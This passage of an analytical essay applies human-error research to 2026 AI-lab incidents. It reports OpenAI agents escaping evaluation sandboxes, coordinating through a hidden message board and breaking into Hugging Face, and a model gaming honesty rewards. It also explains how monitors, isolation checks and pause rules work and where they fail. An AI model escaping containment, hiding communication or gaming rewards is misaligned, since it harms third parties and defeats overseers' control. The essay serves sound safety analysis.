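The advice of 27 June could have been a rule-based mistake. An evaluation of hacking skills will naturally set off alarms designed to catch hackers, so a responder who traces an alert to one has an innocent explanation. The rule that such alerts are harmless probably works on most days. But this time the agents were exploring the network around them and cooperating when they should have been working separately. These were signs that the rule didn't apply. Unlike the radiologists who overlooked the gorilla, the responders had found the signs, so any mistake they made was about what the signs meant.

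Responders trained to look for intruders may have relaxed when they learned that the activity came from the company's own test. Some of OpenAI's later remarks fit this reading. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue. The technical report adds that such behaviour by agents doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

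But the responders' reasons are not public. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) complains that OpenAI's report includes essentially no employee reasoning. The responders may have worked the problem out from scratch, in which case any mistake was knowledge-based. They may also have thought they needed stronger grounds to interrupt another team's work.

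There is better evidence that staff failed to pass information on. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Yet one team had seen agents leaving messages in May, and responders had seen it again in June.

OpenAI's first detailed public account has a similar gap. At the Black Hat security conference in early August, the company's researchers said the board had grown for about two months without staff noticing, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Admits Its Own AI Agents Secretly Built a Hidden Message Board*. Three weeks later, OpenAI reported the sightings of May and June. The speakers may have been simplifying, or they may still not have heard about the sightings.

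The missing information makes the decision to resume on 7 July easier to understand. Fixing a flaw and restarting is a normal response to faulty software, and IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI believed it had solved the problem. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* likewise describes OpenAI locking the software down before it understood the scale of what it was seeing. Leaders who knew that the agents had been sharing techniques for weeks would have had more reason to expect the agents to look for another flaw. The people who restarted the evaluations may therefore have acted sensibly on what they knew, even though the decision was poor given what OpenAI's staff collectively knew.

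Someone who doesn't report a problem may have forgotten to, or may have judged it unimportant. They may also have had no instruction to report it, which would be a latent condition. OpenAI now plans to specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who can decide to stop an activity. This suggests these points were unclear before, although companies also tighten rules that were already adequate.

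Whether the June advice was reasonable depends on the costs and odds as they appeared at the time. Suppose that a day's pause costs $50,000 and would prevent any harm, and that the responders see a 1 in 200 chance that the run will seriously harm another company. The pause is worthwhile if the harm would cost more than $10 million, which a break-in easily could. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the harm would have to cost more than $500 million, and carrying on is much easier to defend. A responder who knew that agents had reached the internet a month earlier should have thought the risk much higher than one who didn't. On the published evidence, OpenAI had enough information to justify a pause, but the individual responders may not have had it.

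### How hindsight affects these judgements

These decisions are difficult to assess fairly now that the result is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the problem in 1975 by giving people short accounts of unfamiliar events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, with several possible outcomes. He told some readers that a particular outcome had occurred and did not tell the others what had happened, then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been.

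Fischhoff found that readers generally rated an outcome as more likely if they believed it had happened, even when he had falsely told them so. They also gave more weight to the details that seemed to lead to it. Asking people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome did not remove this effect, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

OpenAI writes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but it does not say there that an earlier response would have worked. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) make the stronger claim in their headlines that the breach could have been prevented. OpenAI responded on 5 July by shutting down the service and repairing it, but its agents were back on the internet by 8 July. An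 earlier repair of the same kind might also have failed, whereas stopping the evaluations altogether would probably have prevented this break-in.

A summary accompanying Constantin's article also treats two events as one. According to the summary, OpenAI saw the models escape in late May and let the evaluation run, but OpenAI dates the advice not to stop to 27 June and doesn't say what anyone decided in May. Readers who know about the break-in can easily mistake the two events for a single decision.

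Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. Staff didn't miss the June alert, however, since they investigated it and reached a conclusion. Hindsight may also make the warnings look clearer than they were, because investigators who knew about the break-in picked out the events that led to it. OpenAI doesn't say how many other alerts its responders handled in those weeks. If they handled 500 and the rest were harmless, the one on 27 June would have been much harder to recognise than it seems in a timeline of the incident.

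However, the internet access the team saw in May already broke OpenAI's restrictions, so nobody needed to know what happened in July to recognise it as a problem. Hindsight bias is therefore a better defence for the June responders than for whoever should have followed up the May sighting.

A fairer test would be to give experienced responders at other companies the facts available on 27 June, disguised and mixed with cases that ended harmlessly, and ask which runs they would stop. OpenAI commissioned two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident. But Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the decisions of May and June.

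### A warning that reached executives

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reprints a New York Times report about two employees who emailed top executives months before the agents' break-ins. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say no new protections followed. A company spokesman said OpenAI takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

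If this account is right, the warning reached people who had the authority to act, so poor communication doesn't explain the outcome. The executives chose speed over more monitoring. That choice left a latent condition, but it was a violation only if a company rule required more monitoring, and the article mentions no such rule.

Hindsight matters here too, because journalists look for warnings that came true, and executives of a large company may receive many that don't. But this warning was fairly specific, and OpenAI has since acknowledged the weakness it concerned. The company says it had focused its monitoring of models' chains of thought on employees' use of coding agents and paid less attention to research work such as training and evaluations.

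### Why reviewers dismiss correct flags

Anthropic's automated monitors check training environments for faults, such as scoring that a model can cheat, and a person then decides whether each flag is correct. Anthropic found that in some cases reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

An accurate monitor can still produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 environments are faulty, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It flags 18 faulty environments and 49 sound ones, so a reviewer who dismissed all 67 flags without looking would be right 73 per cent of the time.

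A conscientious reviewer can also leave faults in place. If she judges 80 per cent of both the correct flags and the false alarms correctly, she will dismiss about 39 false alarms and 4 real faults. Her record looks good because more than nine in ten of her dismissals are correct. But about 6 of the 20 faulty environments remain in use, including the two that the monitor missed.

The same monitor becomes more or less believable as the number of faults changes.

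| Faulty environments per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 3% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |

If engineers get better at building environments, a larger share of the monitor's flags will be false alarms, and reviewers will have more reason to distrust the flags. A reviewer who learned to ignore the monitor when only 2 environments in 1,000 were faulty would miss many faulty ones if engineers rushed their work for a month and the number rose to 100 in 1,000.

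Anthropic's fault rate seems to have been closer to the bottom row, since more than 10 per cent of its environments needed fixing during the spring freeze. If faults were equally common when reviewers were dismissing flags, two-thirds of the flags from a monitor with these invented error rates would have been correct, and its false alarms would not have been a good reason to ignore it. Anthropic doesn't publish the monitor's accuracy, the number of flags its staff dismissed or how many of those dismissals were correct, so outsiders can't tell how careless the reviewers were.

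The dismissals look like rule-based mistakes if the reviewers examined each flag and relied on the rule that the monitor is usually wrong. If Anthropic required an examination and the reviewers skipped it to save time, the dismissals were violations. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, which suggests that reviewers previously had a lot of discretion. At an hour per flag, a reviewer in the example would need 67 hours to find 18 faults, and Anthropic's overloaded reviewers might well have hurried.

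Anthropic tested the effects of faulty training environments by training a model on 80 real ones in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The comparison models, including the same model before this training, all misbehaved less. The experiment concentrated many faulty environments in one model's training, so it doesn't show how much harm would come from dismissing a few warnings.

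Staff at Anthropic have also acted on warnings. In February 2026 they noticed that Mythos Preview was adding notes addressed to an imaginary reviewer and many disclaimers to earn reward for honesty. They discarded three days of training and changed the environments before continuing. An estimate of how often AI staff dismiss warnings would also need to count the cases where they acted on them.

### The change to Grok's instructions

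In May 2025 xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, announced that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said the change had bypassed its code review process and broken its internal policies.

The change was a violation if the person who made it knew about the review requirement and meant no harm, and sabotage if they meant harm. Either way, one person changed what a widely used chatbot told the public without a second person's agreement. The review requirement evidently depended on people choosing to follow it, a latent condition that would also have let a well-meaning engineer in a hurry skip the review.

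### Which cases show a routine violation

A violation is routine only if people knowingly break a rule and doing so has become normal in their group. None of the published cases clearly meets both conditions.

| Case | Did staff knowingly break a rule? | Was this the group's normal practice? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's advice on 27 June | No evidence of it | Unknown |
| OpenAI executives' reply to the two employees | No evidence of it | Employees describe a pattern of neglecting security |
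| Anthropic's dismissed flags | Unknown | It happened more than once |
| The change to Grok's instructions | Probably, from xAI's account | Unknown |

The weeks before the Hugging Face break-in may not be a case of normalisation of deviance, in which a group gets used to departing from its own standard. Different people may have seen the signs in May and June. The leaders responsible for incident response also say they were unaware of the message board, in which case they can't have grown used to it.

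Another possible violation at OpenAI is in dispute. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three employees who worked on safety, two of whom had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The former employees say they were really dismissed for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, and one says he never shared the company's intellectual property. Even if OpenAI is right, the case would not show that such breaches were normal among its staff. The three also warn that their dismissal has had a chilling effect on former colleagues, which could make staff slower to report what they see.

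OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI described their staff's decisions after finding that something had gone wrong, whereas observers in cockpits and hospitals recorded violations during ordinary work. The companies' accounts would therefore not reveal a shortcut that staff took every day without visible harm.

### Approving agents' requests

Routine violations seem especially likely where staff approve similar requests many times a day. A coding agent may ask before it takes a step that needs extra permission, and the engineer can often approve the step with a single key. If her employer tells her to read every request, approving one without reading it is a violation, and the violation becomes routine once her whole team does the same.

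Some of this checking is now automatic. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a mode in which another model reviews such requests and either blocks a risky step or asks the user to confirm it. Anthropic uses automated checks on some of its employees' most autonomous agents. Neither company's account of its 2026 incidents gives the share of requests its own staff approve or how long they spend on each.

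The share of requests approved would, by itself, be weak evidence of how carefully people read them. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, an engineer who reads everything and judges it perfectly will approve 99.9 per cent of requests on average, while one who reads nothing will approve them all. After 1,000 requests, there is a better than one in three chance that the careful engineer has met no dangerous ones and that the two records are identical. The time spent on each request would distinguish the engineers better, since nobody can read a forty-line script in one second.

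## Trials of remedies and the measures AI developers have adopted

A manager who finds that engineers approve agents' requests without reading them could send a stern email, ask for a second approval, or have software block the most dangerous requests. Hospitals have tried similar remedies for their errors, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Matching the remedy to the error

A slip calls for a design that blocks the wrong action, since the person already knows the right one. For example, the release software could block the standard version from going to colleagues who should get the restricted one, even if the engineer typed the usual name out of habit.

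A lapse calls for a reminder when the step is due. A red banner that stays on the screen while logging is off helps the engineer more than a paragraph in the manual. A checklist can remind staff of a series of steps. Software can also keep the release from finishing until logging is back on, which is roughly how researchers eliminated the forgotten step in the tracker game.

Neither remedy helps much with mistakes, because someone who believes in a bad plan will complete every check while carrying it out. Training can teach a rule that person lacks, but if they have learned a wrong rule, someone outside the team who doesn't share it probably needs to challenge it. For violations, the best remedy is often an easier procedure, such as permissions that take ten minutes to obtain instead of three days.

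Telling people to do better, or punishing them, can influence only what they decide to do. It may deter some violations if people expect to be caught. But an engineer who types the wrong name by accident made no decision that a threat could have changed. She might concentrate harder for a week after a warning, but nobody can keep that up through hundreds of routine actions, and fear gives her a reason to hide the next slip.

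Managers can still easily come to believe that punishment works. Suppose an engineer makes one serious slip in every 500 releases. Even if she isn't punished for a slip, she has an 82 per cent chance of getting through her next 100 releases without another. A manager who disciplines her will therefore probably see a long run of good releases and credit the discipline.

### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

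The best-known study of a checklist took place in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, in 2007 and 2008. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared outcomes for two groups of surgical patients, one treated before the hospitals introduced a 19-item World Health Organization checklist and one treated after. Staff go through the items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items catch lapses, such as a forgotten antibiotic or an uncounted sponge. Others make staff talk to each other, for example by having everyone give their name and role and having the surgeon describe any critical steps.

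A much larger test came later in Ontario, which from July 2010 required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at each hospital in three-month periods before and after that hospital introduced one.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
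|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Share of day surgery | about 10% | about 61% |

The changes in deaths and complications in Ontario were small enough to be due to chance, though the checklist may still have helped there. The result is consistent with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise. If the small fall observed was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in the later period. But the result makes it very unlikely that deaths nearly halved in Ontario, as they did in the first study.

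Both studies compared a hospital with its own past, so other changes over the same months could explain the results. Staff at the eight hospitals also knew they were being studied and may have worked more carefully because of it. Haynes and colleagues found that the results held whether or not an observer was in the room, but this is only partly reassuring because the staff knew about the study either way.

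The rise in the number of patients who got every safety step is too small to explain the checklist's full effect. Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic steps, and the share of patients who got all six rose from 34.2 to 56.7 per cent. If only those extra patients had benefited, their risk of a complication would have had to fall by about 18 percentage points to produce the overall drop of 4 points, but the average risk was only 11 per cent to begin with. Patients who got more of the steps, but not all six, must account for some of the difference. Better communication in the operating room and the effect of being in a study may also have contributed.

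### Why one checklist gave different results

A checklist can prevent only the omissions that people would otherwise make. Suppose forgetting an antibiotic raises a patient's chance of infection by 5 percentage points, and a checklist catches half of the times staff forget. The checklist then prevents 10 infections per 1,000 operations at a hospital where staff would otherwise forget the antibiotic for 40 per cent of patients, but only 1 where they would forget it for 4 per cent.

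Before the study, only two of the eight hospitals routinely confirmed the patient's identity and the site of the operation aloud in the operating room, and none held formal team briefings, so several had a lot of room to improve. In the four hospitals in richer countries, which are the fairer comparison with Ontario, the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, but that fall could have been due to chance.

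The eight hospitals also introduced the checklist differently from those in Ontario. Each of the eight had a local project leader and management support. The researchers told each leader where the hospital was falling short, visited every site, and let staff adapt the checklist to their own routine. Ontario did not require team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of special programme or course.

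Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports on an editorial by Lucian Leape, a patient-safety specialist at Harvard, who doubted such figures. Ticking a box is quicker than getting a busy team to stop and talk. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital whose staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39 per cent of operations. Patients there were less likely to die only if the team had completed it. That comparison is doubtful, because teams are most likely to skip the checklist when they are rushing to save a dying patient.

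Training and coaching may not make the checklist effective either. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which hospital staff received team training, monitoring and coaching along with the checklist. Deaths stayed at about 1 per cent among 6,935 patients. Infections after bowel surgery fell by half, but the researchers compared infection rates in seven kinds of surgery, and there is about a 30 per cent chance that at least one of seven comparisons will look significant by luck.

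Luck can also make a single hospital's success misleading. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about five significant changes among 101 hospitals. If only the six had published their results, the checklist would have looked very effective. Similarly, an AI developer that has a good quarter after introducing a release checklist can't tell from that result alone whether the checklist helped.

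### Barcode scanners

Barcode scanners are a remedy for slips such as picking up the wrong packet. *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon et al., 2010) found lower error rates on the units of one academic hospital after it introduced scanning than before. The hospital introduced the scanners as part of an electronic medication record, so the study can't show how much of the improvement was due to scanning alone.

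Barcode scanning can catch errors even when a nurse forgets to be careful, but only if she uses the scanner, and many nurses work around it. Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, reviewed 11 studies from six countries. All 11 reported obstacles to scanning, and 8 reported workarounds. Pilot tests, round-the-clock support and involving nurses in the planning all helped. The review lists comparisons of how well nurses and wards used the scanners as an obstacle, which is some evidence against using league tables to improve compliance.

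The scanner also misses some errors because it checks the container's label and not its contents. Some staff described a false sense of security.

### A second nurse

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a child's medicine, much as AI developers require two engineers to approve a change. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared it with the patient's records.

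The rules required a second check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses made one for more than nine in ten. But in 92.5 per cent of cases the check was "primed", meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose. Only 36 doses, or 1 per cent, got an independent check. Errors did not differ significantly between doses with a second check and those without.

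This is poor evidence against independent checking, because 36 cases are too few to test it. It also doesn't quite show that primed checks are worthless, because the odds of an error could have been anywhere from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher with a check. The time required is clearer, at an average of 6.4 minutes per check, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

Optional checks were linked to better results. When the rules didn't require a second nurse to check a dose, staff asked for one about a quarter of the time, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those doses. This may be because nurses who ask for a check take the answer more seriously, and the colleagues they ask look harder. But nobody assigned the checks at random, and more careful nurses may also ask more often. Better evidence is scarce. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration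 errors* found 13 studies of varying quality, only three of them randomised, including one in a simulated setting.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* uses interviews and observation on children's wards to help explain why nurses let the required second check become less rigorous. It describes the check as "performative at best". Staff and time were short, and some nurses thought the check superfluous for a familiar drug. One said, "It was right on Wednesday, it's still right today." She was probably correct nearly every time, which is why the habit of skimping on the check is so hard to change.

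The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and finish her own check before looking at her colleague's. At an AI developer, the second engineer would read what the evaluation needs, work out the right network settings, and only then open the proposed change. This is slower than reading a colleague's summary and agreeing with it, so a company could probably do this only for the settings that matter most.

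### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA pilots.

The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of errors and near misses from pilots, controllers and others. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to report their errors to the regulator, which could fine them or suspend their licences. NASA removes names and identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional breach of the rules within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't cover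 accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

Reports of this kind can show that an error is possible, which was all TWA's pilots needed to know, but they don't measure how often errors happen. A shared channel for reporting near misses might similarly have led Anthropic to search its records before OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to, but only if someone had noticed a near miss and felt safe reporting it.

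### Just culture and the objection about accountability

A reporting system needs a rule about whom to punish. Reason proposed a "just culture", and hospitals now commonly use a version that Kuitunen and colleagues divide into human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour. An engineer who clicks on the wrong version has made a human error, and her employer should support her and fix the screen. One who approves changes unread because her whole team does so is taking a risk she no longer notices. Her employer should coach her, remove whatever makes careful reading difficult, and stop rewarding speed. One who knows that an agent has got onto the internet and silences the alarm to meet a deadline is reckless, and may deserve dismissal.

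Critics object that blameless review can weaken accountability. If every inquiry concludes that the system failed, nobody has to answer for the failure, including the managers who designed the system. People who were harmed may reasonably want more than a list of improvements. Employees may also learn that carelessness has no consequences for them.

Part of this objection applies to blanket amnesties but not to a just culture, which keeps punishment for recklessness. The harder problem is deciding where recklessness starts. James Reason recommends a substitution test, which asks whether a comparable colleague would have done the same in that position. If so, punishing one person achieves little. The test works well for slips, but everyone on a team that shares a dangerous habit would pass it, and hindsight can bias anyone who applies it after an accident.

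The employer usually decides which conduct to punish, and it has an interest in that decision. Staff who see a dispute like the one over OpenAI's three dismissed safety employees may keep quiet about errors, whichever side is right. Aviation addressed this problem by sending reports to an agency that doesn't employ, license or punish pilots.

Accountability also doesn't require blame. A company can withhold an engineer's name and still publish what she believed, what her instructions were, and which executive decided how much to spend on checking. The objection is strongest against a blameless review that leaves out the executive too.

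### Anthropic's checks before evaluations and training

Some of the measures that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in August 2026 closely resemble these remedies. The comparisons in the table are inferences, since neither company presents its measures this way.

| Measure | Errors it addresses | Closest remedy with evidence | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: verify isolation before every evaluation | Slips, lapses and shared false beliefs | Surgical checklist | Whether the check was thorough |
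| Anthropic: re-certify repaired training environments | Mostly mistakes | Second nurse | Whether a flagged fault is real |
| Anthropic: stop staff accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards | Slips and lapses | Redesigned tracker game | Which jobs are exempt |
| OpenAI: technical bar on internet access for high-risk work | Slips and lapses | Redesigned tracker game | Which work is high-risk |
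| OpenAI: pause unless an alert proves false within 30 minutes | Rule-based mistakes | None of the hospital remedies | What counts as proof |

Anthropic now wants testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment has no internet access, and it has asked outside organisations that test its less restricted models to commit to doing the same. It also wants testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to get out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. It wants them to confirm that the task is possible too, because models given an impossible task tend to look for other routes.

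A program that tries to connect would be a far more independent check than a nurse who has just heard the dose. But Anthropic doesn't say whether software or a person verifies the isolation, or whether an evaluation can start without that check. If an engineer only ticks a box marked "isolated", the measure could end up like Ontario's checklists, with near-perfect compliance on paper.

Anthropic has also added a classifier, a program that monitors for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This offers some protection if the first check fails, provided the two checks don't depend on the same settings.

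Anthropic re-certified its training environments earlier, during the freeze in April. Staff wrote a specification that every environment must meet, and the environments' owners tested and repaired them. Each repaired environment then had to pass a rebuilt review process before it could return to training. The specification gives reviewers something to check against other than the owner's account of what the environment does. Reviewers still have to decide whether a flag is right, and Anthropic accepts that some flawed environments get through.

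The search found faults, flagging more than 10 per cent of environments, but this doesn't show how many it missed. Anthropic could estimate that number by having two groups review the same sample separately. If one group finds 40 faults and the other finds 30, with 20 found by both, the sample probably contains about 60 faults, including 10 that both groups missed. The true number is higher if the groups tend to miss the same kinds of fault.

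A remedy can also leave some systems unprotected. In April Anthropic began a wider security drive, moving about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy and setting its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. The company says it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies. The block on Anthropic's clusters did not cover an environment that Irregular had built.

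As of 31 August, Anthropic was still building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Such controls are well suited to slips and lapses because they work whether or not the engineer is paying attention. But some staff have to switch safeguards off to do their jobs, so the software must allow exceptions. Someone who regularly runs exempt evaluations could then choose the exempt setting out of habit for a run that should have safeguards.

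### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI now connects its monitors to a system that pages staff at any hour about the most severe alerts. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Before this rule, the responders who looked into the June alert could let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it.

That is an improvement, but it might not have changed the outcome in June. The responders had correctly traced the scanning to a test of hacking skills. People would disagree about whether such an alert is false, since the scanning was real but its source was innocent. Settling that question in OpenAI's planned escalation rules would probably matter more than the exact number of minutes.

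Agents can also do a lot in half an hour. On 26 June they obtained an administrator token for OpenAI's internal package service at 20:15 and had created two administrator accounts by 20:37. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity, so a pause could come an hour after the discovery even if everyone met the targets. The break-in at Hugging Face took much longer to develop. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before it, though the company made this claim already knowing the details of the incident.

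Airlines have a similar rule against landing from an unstable approach, and crews nearly always broke it in the data the NTSB cited. Pausing a large experiment is expensive and may annoy its owners, so OpenAI's responders will be under some pressure to dismiss an alert as false as the 30-minute deadline nears. The company could measure how often they wrongly dismiss alerts by having other staff re-examine a sample of them. It is also working on software to end an evaluation when nobody answers the page, so that decision would not need human judgement.

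OpenAI's technical bar on internet access relies less on its staff. High-risk work must run behind two separate layers of network isolation, so one wrong setting shouldn't be enough to open a route out. Hospital scanners that check drug packets only have to catch staff errors, but OpenAI's controls must also contain its agents, which found a way out through a service the company had provided for downloading software. A barrier that stops every slip by the staff may still fail against the agents, so OpenAI plans to keep attacking its own controls with automated tools.

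Tighter controls can also produce new violations. Anthropic has reduced the number of people with standing access to sensitive systems, and OpenAI now lets lower-risk projects use its controlled internet service only case by case. Both changes make sense, but an engineer who now waits two days for access they used to have has a reason to borrow a colleague's. A nurse who copies a patient's torn wristband has much the same reason, which is to avoid delaying the work. The companies could get early warning of such violations by recording how long access requests wait.
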